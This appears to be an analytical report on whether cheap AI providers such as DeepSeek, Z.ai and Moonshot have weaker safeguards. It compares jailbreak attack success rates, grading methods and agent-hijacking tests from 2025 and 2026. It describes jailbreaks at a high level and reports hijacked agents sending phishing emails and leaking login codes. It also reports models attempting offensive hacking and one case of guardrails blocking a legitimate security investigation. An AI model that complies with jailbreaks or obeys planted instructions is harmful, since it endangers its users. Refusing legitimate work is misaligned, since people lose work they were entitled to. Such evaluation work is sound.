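# Safeguard quality among low-cost AI model providers under price competition

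## What are safeguards, and what makes a model or provider cheap?

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping with harmful requests, such as writing working malware or advising on how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers train their models to decline such requests, and the companies that run the models can add filters and monitor customers' accounts for misuse. All of this costs money, and sellers of AI charge very different prices. Rai reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) that in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek set the price of its V4 Pro model at up to $3.96 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Anthropic charged $50 for its Fable 5. Safeguards are much harder for customers to compare than prices, because they are largely what economists call a credence quality, one that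 the buyer cannot judge even after using the product.

### Three layers of safeguards

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer does this before release and pays for the staff time and computing then. Testers call it a model-level safeguard because its effects are stored in the weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone who copies that file also gets the trained refusals.

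System-level safeguards sit outside the model. A host, the company whose servers run the model, can screen incoming requests, outgoing answers, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Many filters are themselves small AI models, so they add computing costs and delay to every request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one such filter, whose smallest version is meant for screening every request where throughput, cost and memory matter most. Some filters are free to download, so hosts need not build their own, but they don't have to use one either. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces a free classifier, leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" they act on its output.

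Abuse monitoring deals with people, where a filter deals with one message at a time. The host watches accounts and traffic and restricts or bans users who misuse the model, and it goes on paying for this as long as it sells access. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, has the term "access safeguards" for measures that keep a bad actor out altogether, as a ban does. It adds "maintenance safeguards", the work of keeping the other measures effective as new jailbreaks appear. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse.)

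The layers become separate when a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published for anyone to download and run.

| Layer | Where it sits | Who pays, and when | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | The developer, before release | Comes with every copy, but the new owner can remove it |
| System-level filters | On the host's servers, around the model | The host, on every request | Gone, unless the new host adds its own |
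| Abuse monitoring | In the host's accounts and logs | The host, for as long as it sells access | Gone, unless the new host sells access and watches its customers |

OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss model card* that after it releases a model's weights, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke anyone's access, and that some developers and enterprises will need extra safeguards to replicate the system-level protections in its own products. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the safeguards for open-weight models into five stages: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. A developer that publishes its weights controls the last two stages only for the copies it runs itself.

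The new owner of an open-weight model can remove even its refusal training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed one such model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust these are. A test that relies on prompts alone therefore gives a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

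### Four kinds of cheapness

"Cheap" can mean at least four things, and they bear on safeguards in different ways.

DeepSeek is the standard example of a low-cost developer, a company that builds its own models and sells access well below the usual price for similar capability. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models on his weblog, tabulated list prices in April 2026. A million tokens of output from V4 Pro cost $3.48, against $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (Part of that gap is a gap in capability, since CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.)

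The expensive developers also each sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their flagships. In Willison's table, output cost $1.25 from GPT-5.4 Nano, $1.50 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $5 from Claude Haiku 4.5. Users can be switched to a budget model without choosing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a mini version of the model handled a user's remaining queries after they reached a usage limit.

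A third-party host sells access to an open-weight model that another company developed. Its rivals can offer the same weights, so price is an obvious way to compete. Refusal training comes with the weights at no cost to the host, but the host has to pay for its own filters and monitoring. If price competition between hosts weakens safeguards, it will probably weaken those two. The same model may therefore behave differently from one seller to the next. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers and warned that results might differ on the developers' own services or a third-party host, especially for security and safeguards.

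Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which can save a developer much of the work of building a capable model from the ground up. Whether a model was distilled does not determine what its developer charges, but news coverage makes the two easy to confuse. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026), for example, reports a price cut alongside the Trump administration's accusation that Chinese firms distil American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI, which is not considered a low-cost developer, also used "large-scale distillation" to train its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that it trained an older model, V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books, and that it did not intentionally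 add OpenAI's outputs in the closing phase of pre-training, though some of the pages it had crawled contained many of them. The statement does not cover V4.

The categories overlap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.28 for output in April, was the budget tier of a low-cost developer, and a gpt-oss model on a bargain host is a distilled model from an expensive developer, sold by a cheap provider. But the possible causes of a weak safeguard differ by category. A budget model may refuse badly because it is small, and a distilled model may do so because it learned the teacher model's skills without its refusals. A low-cost developer's flagship may refuse badly because the company spent little on refusal training, which is the only one of these causes that is clearly about saving money on safety.

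### Price per token and cost per task

List prices are also a poor guide to what a customer pays. Leaving aside discounts for repeated input, the cost of a task is

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

and models differ enormously in the number of tokens they use. Reasoning models are the main culprit, because they write out long working before the answer and the customer pays for it as output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair on each set, 252 comparisons in all. In 55 of them (21.8%) the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash, with a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's, came out 22% dearer over the whole workload. When they left the working out of the bill, reversals fell by 70%. A revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, with 12 tasks,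 puts the share of reversals at 32%.

CAISI ran into the same problem in its May 1, 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It wanted to compare V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model, and it excluded models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini remained. The report therefore compares a low-cost developer's flagship with an expensive developer's budget model, at roughly equal capability. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, each with a margin of error of tens of points.

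V4 Pro's list price was higher than GPT-5.4 mini's for input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but lower for output ($3.48 against $4.50). On a hypothetical task with 10,000 tokens of fresh input and 20,000 of output, V4 Pro would cost 8.7 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 9.75 cents, making V4 Pro about 11% cheaper. But if V4 Pro needed 30,000 tokens of output to reach the same answer, it would cost about 12.2 cents, or 25% more than GPT-5.4 mini, at the same list prices.

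On CAISI's real tasks, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for. It also excluded two of its nine benchmarks, one because its cost method could not yet handle the scoring and the other because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These choices don't appear intended to favor either model, but the result covers only the seven remaining benchmarks.

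CAISI's cost comparison also reflects one week's prices. It uses DeepSeek's full list price, although a temporary 75% discount was already running when CAISI published its figures. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* reported that the company later made the cut permanent. At a quarter of the price and with the same token counts, V4 Pro's worst benchmark would go from 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini to about 65% cheaper. In August, DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak rates. The output price rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other hours, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported increases of as much as 1,100% on some rates. Any claim that a provider is cheap, and that its safeguards are weak for that reason, should therefore give the dates of both the price and the safeguard test.

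### How testers measure safeguards

The simplest test of safeguards gives a model harmful requests in plain words and counts the refusals. A harder test uses a jailbreak with the same requests. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request but answered 98% to 100% of them when a jailbreak was used. The best-known figures on DeepSeek, from NIST (2025), also come from jailbreak tests, in which DeepSeek answered 94% of malicious requests and American models answered 8%.

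The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when the tester uses a jailbreak. It looks like a plain percentage, but a lot hangs on the number of tries. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

so an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try works about 60% of the time over 90 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, who give that example, also asked an older open-weight model, Llama 2, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times with no jailbreak at all. When a language model graded the answers for usefulness, half of the requests counted as successes.

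CAISI's cyber test of GLM-5.2 used 30 requests, all with an openly malicious purpose, because much computer-security work is innocent and a model may be right to help with it. For each model, CAISI then selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This is a reasonable way to represent an attacker who tries many jailbreaks, but the resulting success rate shouldn't be compared with one from a study that tried only one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this kind of mistake to judging a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate. They argue that systems should be ranked by attack success only if the rates estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately.

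Accuracy depends mostly on the grader, since studies with thousands of answers usually use software to grade them. The crudest graders search for stock refusal phrases and count every other answer as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues graded one attack in three ways across 150 combinations of request and model. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model grading for usefulness gave 2.7%. They also read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request.

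Those 31 were answers, but useless ones. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a marking scheme to catch them, in which a grader notes whether the model refused (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is. The score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success, so an answer with 3 on both scales just fails. Strict marking has its own errors, though. In a comparison of eight grading methods on one dataset, *JailMeter* (2026) found that StrongREJECT caught only about 26% of the real successes, while another method caught 85% but was wrong in nearly half of the cases that it flagged. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as success in the first place, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) stresses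 in its comparison of six widely used graders.

CAISI reports two numbers for this reason, the share of answers that fully comply and the amount of relevant detail in them. The two don't always change together, and jailbreaks often lowered the level of detail in GLM-5.2's answers. Neither number measures correctness. CAISI states that its biology test does not assess accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer counts against the model on that test.

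Agent hijacking needs a different test because the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The tester has an AI agent work through emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing planted instructions, and counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The first setting to check when comparing cheap and expensive providers is whether system-level safeguards were on. In CAISI's safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report, the American models ran with their filters on, as the public gets them. Three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, ran with no filters added, as they would for someone hosting them at home or in a company. Both setups are realistic, but some of the American models' refusals may have come from the filters, so the gap between the two groups mixes the quality of refusal training with the presence of a filter. To compare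 refusal training alone, a tester would have to run both groups without filters, as CAISI did for its capability tests.

Those results also don't describe the service DeepSeek sells. Struppek and colleagues tested the company's official paid service, where any filter it runs on requests could have blocked the attacks. Any such filter stopped at most 2% of them.

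## What did the 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models find?

The claim that cheap AI models are unsafe took hold in the last days of January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Reports put R1's training cost at roughly $6 million, which was tiny by the industry's standards. Security companies quickly tested the model. The best-known result came from Cisco, which sells networking and security products and reported that R1 failed to block any harmful requests in its test.

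### Cisco's 50 requests

The testers came from Robust Intelligence, now a part of Cisco, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviors, and the sample covered cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities. For each request, a program searched automatically for a jailbreak that would make the model comply. Software then checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the successes. The whole exercise cost less than $50. (Fortune (2025) described the 50 as common jailbreak prompts, but they were harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks.)

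R1's attack success rate was 100%. SecurityWeek reported 26% for o1 and 36% to 96% for the other models. Capacity attributed the 36% to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* attributed the 96% to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. TechRadar also listed 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which isn't a real model. Readers' comments under Cisco's post suggest the figure was for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

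Some later accounts misread these numbers as the share of attacks that each model blocked, which reverses the ranking. Cisco described its measure as the percentage of behaviors for which the program found a jailbreak. It also wrote that o1 blocked a majority of attacks, which would be false if o1 had blocked only 26%.

Cisco used 50 requests, so the four-point gap between R1 and Llama amounts to only two requests. A model that blocks 4% of such attacks on average would let all 50 through about one time in eight (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13). The result is therefore good evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude, but almost no evidence that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama, which was made by Meta, a wealthy company.

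Cisco nevertheless suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have compromised the model's safety. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to math problems. The test can't support Cisco's suggestion, because it compared finished models and did not vary the training methods. o1 is also a reasoning model, and it did best of all. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause, since by Cisco's own description DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from a large one, which would not have changed the large one. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it recommended that businesses add third-party guardrails and offers an AI security product of its own.

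Cisco's argument was also about what R1 cost to train, not what customers paid to use it. A company can charge a high price for a model that was cheap to train, or the reverse.

Axios's *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that Enkrypt AI, a security start-up, drew harmful content from DeepSeek in 45% of its tests. The gap between this figure and the 100% reported elsewhere probably has more to do with the tests than with the model. Axios also reported that Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, used basic jailbreaks to get phishing emails and malware from R1. DeepSeek did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

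*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's ordinary chat model. Low price can't explain the difference, because both models came from the same low-cost developer. The study raised the possibility that training a model to reason had weakened its safeguards.

### CAISI's evaluation

The US government's test followed on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

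When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two did no better. CAISI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but a gap of 86 points is too large to be due to chance even with only a few dozen. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. CAISI's 94% falls outside the first range, so Ticong's figures are best treated as approximate.

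CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which planted instructions make an agent act against its user. It used AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI ran the framework's standard scenarios and added its own, according to NIST.

Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away the user's login credentials. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, but press accounts give some of the rates. Ticong reported that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost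 Concerns* gave a rate of 48% for V3.1 sending phishing emails, against zero for the leading American model. If those figures are even roughly right, the models posed a practical danger to customers, because an agent that attackers can hijack more than a third of the time isn't fit to read email.

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This test had little to do with safeguards against misuse, since a model could do badly on it and still refuse every request for malware.

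### How fair was the comparison?

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the tests of Chinese models. Within days of the announcement, Republican congressman Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would help a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

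None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check which models CAISI chose for comparison. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Cisco's test, attack success rates against American models had ranged from 26% to 96%, and CAISI did not include Meta's model, the weakest of them. CAISI therefore showed that DeepSeek's safeguards were far weaker than those of two American companies, not US models in general. The comparison was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, that same week, as Tom's Hardware pointed out.

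A more serious objection is that the tests bypassed DeepSeek's own service. Ticong reported that CAISI ran the models from locally held weights instead of the companies' own services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of the other three. Any filter on DeepSeek's service therefore played no part, as in CAISI's 2026 tests, and the results describe downloaded copies of its models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

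One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If CAISI ran it without filters and it was among the models that Ticong placed between 5% and 12%, then refusal training alone was enough to resist that jailbreak. The missing filter would then explain little of DeepSeek's 94%.

### DeepSeek's own figures

The best evidence on both objections comes from DeepSeek, which had an incentive to make its models look good. The company's Nature paper on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), includes a long safety report. The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from drug dealing to academic cheating, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o graded each answer as unsafe, safe (a relevant answer with suitable cautions) or a rejection. Its grades matched human grades in over 95% of sampled cases.

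They then repeated the test, combining the questions at random with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. They ran DeepSeek's models both with and without the filter from the company's official service. The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use.

| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak | Rejections, with a jailbreak |
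|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for R1 alone is strong evidence against the suspicion that CAISI rigged its test. DeepSeek used different questions, different jailbreaks and a different grader, and still found that the jailbreaks worked on R1 in most cases. Like Cisco, it also found that o1 was the most resistant model and R1 the least.

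DeepSeek's summary of these results is more favorable than the results themselves. Guo and colleagues describe R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where the two models were three points apart, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues also write that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behavior exceptionally well. Its unsafe rate in that category was 6.6% with the filter on, but 28.9% without it, the highest of any model in the comparison.

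On HarmBench, the benchmark that Cisco used, R1 alone scored 35 out of 100 for safety, compared with 67 for V3 alone and 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 would probably have answered many of Cisco's 50 requests without a jailbreak. Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to requests that infringe copyright, such as asking for song lyrics, which are very different from requests about weapons or malware. The score rose to 58 when they hid R1's written reasoning from the grader, so some of the unsafe material appeared only in the reasoning.

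The filter first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If something matches, the system sends the question and answer to V3 with a set of safety rules, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the answer. By DeepSeek's figures, the filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak from 85.9% to 4.3%. The weights were identical in both runs, so the host mainly determined what a user could get out of R1. Guo and colleagues advise anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar filter.

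The filter may not be quite that good, though. With it on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to plain ones (4.3% against 8.5%), the reverse of what one would expect. This is probably because the filter is good at detecting familiar jailbreaks, and DeepSeek chose both the filter and the jailbreaks. The test also used only sensitive questions, so it can't show how often the filter would withdraw a harmless answer. And when Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's paid service in 2026, nearly everything got through. The company may run the filter only in its chat app, where withdrawing an answer makes more sense, or the filter may not have detected the attack.

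### A cheaper model with stronger safeguards

CAISI also found that, across 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost on average 35% less than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, to perform at a similar level. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, the budget version of OpenAI's flagship. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's models appeared cheaper, but the advantage disappeared once CAISI counted retries and tool use. This complicates any attempt to explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards by its low prices.

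DeepSeek's V3.1, the model with the weak safeguards, therefore cost more than GPT-5 mini per finished task. If GPT-5 mini's own attack success rate was anywhere near the 8% that NIST gave for the American models as a group, this pair is a counterexample to any rule that cheap models are always unsafe. Cheap models could still tend to be less safe, since one pair isn't enough to judge the rest of the market. The comparison is also limited because CAISI chose GPT-5 mini to match V3.1's performance and, according to Daily Security Review, acknowledged difficulties in comparing the costs directly. By the spring of 2026, in CAISI's next comparison of this kind, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the cheaper model on most benchmarks.

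A narrower version of the price explanation is that DeepSeek skimped on safety work to keep its own costs down. The example of GPT-5 mini doesn't rule this out. OpenAI had to develop safeguards for GPT-5 anyway and could presumably reuse much of that work in the smaller model, so the price of GPT-5 mini is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spent on safety. DeepSeek had no expensive flagship model to help cover such costs.

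The details in *DeepSeek-R1* give little sign that DeepSeek simply skimped on safety. V3 and R1 were built from the same base model, and V3 by itself gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of jailbroken questions, not far from GPT-4o's 30.4%. The problem arose mostly in the training that taught R1 to reason. DeepSeek did address safety in that training, using 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe to train a second model that scored R1's answers for harmlessness. For helpfulness, it used 66,000 pairs of answers.

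However, DeepSeek applied the scores for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues give a technical reason: with more steps, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of improving. That may fully explain the choice, or a richer company might have built a better scoring model and trained for longer. The small number of steps is consistent with *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which called R1's safety problems unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training.

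DeepSeek's priorities probably mattered as well. Ticong noted that the political slant CAISI measured was present in the downloaded weights, so it did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Some of the slant may have come from web pages in DeepSeek's training data. But if DeepSeek added it deliberately, the company had the resources to train firm behavior into a model on subjects its government cares about, and it did not get comparable results for malware.

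DeepSeek's safety report is the closest the company has come to a reply. It mainly argues that open-weight models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people run their own copies without a filter. That is true, but it doesn't explain why V3 held up so much better than R1 when neither had a filter. Huawei took a more practical approach, working with Zhejiang University to produce a modified version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to Ticong, Huawei claims this version blocks nearly all common threats. If that is right, the R1 weights DeepSeek released could have had much stronger safeguards.

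## Have low-cost developers' safeguards improved in 2026?

In 2026 tests, the newest models from low-cost Chinese developers refused openly harmful questions more reliably than DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025. But at least one still failed almost completely against jailbreaks, and safeguards did not stop three others from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from outsiders, because the developers publish very little. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Government test results can also be slow to come out. A former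 State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat internally for months.

The clearest evidence of improvement would come from running the same test on a developer's old and new models. The 2026 tests mostly use different requests, jailbreaks and graders from the 2025 tests, so only very large differences between the two years' results are good evidence of change.

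### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V4 Pro probably handles direct requests better than its predecessors. In May 2026 it refused every direct request that Struppek and colleagues made about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The earlier R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the direct questions in DeepSeek's own 2025 test. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since DeepSeek's included milder matters such as academic cheating.

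Struppek and colleagues tried three jailbreaks, which got past V4 Pro's safeguards 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time. They estimate that the three take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes and require no expertise in machine learning. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse, but V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The 15-minute attack reflects worst on DeepSeek. It used a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, V3.2, and posted on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't patch weights that people have already downloaded, but V4 Pro was a new set of weights, so DeepSeek had a chance to train against the jailbreak before release. It could also have screened for the jailbreak on its own paid service, where the researchers ran the attack. The jailbreak is a fixed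 text that works across many requests, and detecting a known text is about the cheapest kind of filtering. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for this failure. More likely, fixing the weakness was a low priority, or DeepSeek wasn't tracking what people posted about its models.

CAISI's own evaluation of V4 Pro, published on May 1, covers capability and cost but has no safeguard results. The closest thing to an official follow-up is CAISI's July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which includes DeepSeek V4 for comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese models it tested.

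Models also seem to refuse less reliably when they work as agents, using software tools to carry out a task instead of just answering a question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, includes a test of 194 openly malicious agent tasks with no jailbreak. DeepSeek's budget model, V4 Flash, fully refused 58.8% of them, compared with 69.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 71.6% for GLM-5.2. K2-Horizon's own model came last, at 58.2%. V4 Flash is smaller than V4 Pro and the tasks were different, so its score doesn't contradict V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests, but it is a reason not to assume that such a record would carry over to agents.

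DeepSeek has since paid for an outside evaluation of a later version of V4 Pro, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The terms did not allow DeepSeek to revise or veto the findings. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, tested V4.1 Flash without funding from DeepSeek and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several tests of agent behavior, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

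### Z.ai

GLM-5.2 offers the best evidence that a low-cost developer's refusals can withstand a jailbreak. In CAISI's test, it refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests when CAISI used a single common jailbreak. Choosing the best of 30 should make the attack stronger, so an easier test is unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's better result. But the models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show that either company improved.

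Z.ai managed this with fairly little revenue, which CAISI put at $105 million for 2025. However, investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could presumably raise money for safety work. Its results suggest that a developer doesn't need revenue on OpenAI's scale to train a model whose refusals withstand public jailbreaks.

However, those refusals depended on the request sounding malicious. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can from the flaw. CAISI let each model work for up to 300 turns and counted how many turns it completed before its safeguards stopped it.

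Whether that is a failure is debatable, because security researchers build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer could reasonably allow this kind of work, but criminals could then get the same help by leaving out their motive, so refusing only those who admit to bad intentions won't stop many people.

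In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. It did better on agent hijacking. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events or documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of task and hiding place. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This search covered only one task and one kind of hiding place.

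*K2-Horizon* has less reassuring results on planted instructions. GLM-5.2 fully refused in only 9 of 40 such tasks, though this was the best score of the four models. The two tests don't measure quite the same thing, because an agent can ignore a planted instruction and continue the user's task without refusing.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, doesn't seem to have closed the gap in cyber safeguards. The company released it in August after a two-week delay for extra safety testing. In later tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and refused no offensive task, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic reported that relatively simple techniques could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's finding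 is consistent with its report.

### Moonshot AI

The official evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3 is narrower. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release in July, reports that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. (The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a real company.)

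The Kimi K3 assessment mainly tested capability, and the two institutes didn't measure how often the model refuses harmful questions or how often jailbreaks succeed. CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and political censorship. CAISI tested the safeguards of a later model, Kimi K2.6, for its GLM-5.2 report, but the Kimi K3 assessment didn't repeat those tests. The government results therefore can't show whether Moonshot's safeguards have improved.

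An academic test of earlier models suggests that Moonshot started with weak safeguards. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a Chinese-language benchmark of 9,415 plain and adversarial questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers to 28.4%, compared with 23.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, even though it refused far more often (31.7% against 11.9%). Ranking the two by refusals alone would have reversed their order, because a model can refuse many harmless questions and still answer dangerous ones. Models from two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and MiniMax, gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than either in the same test.

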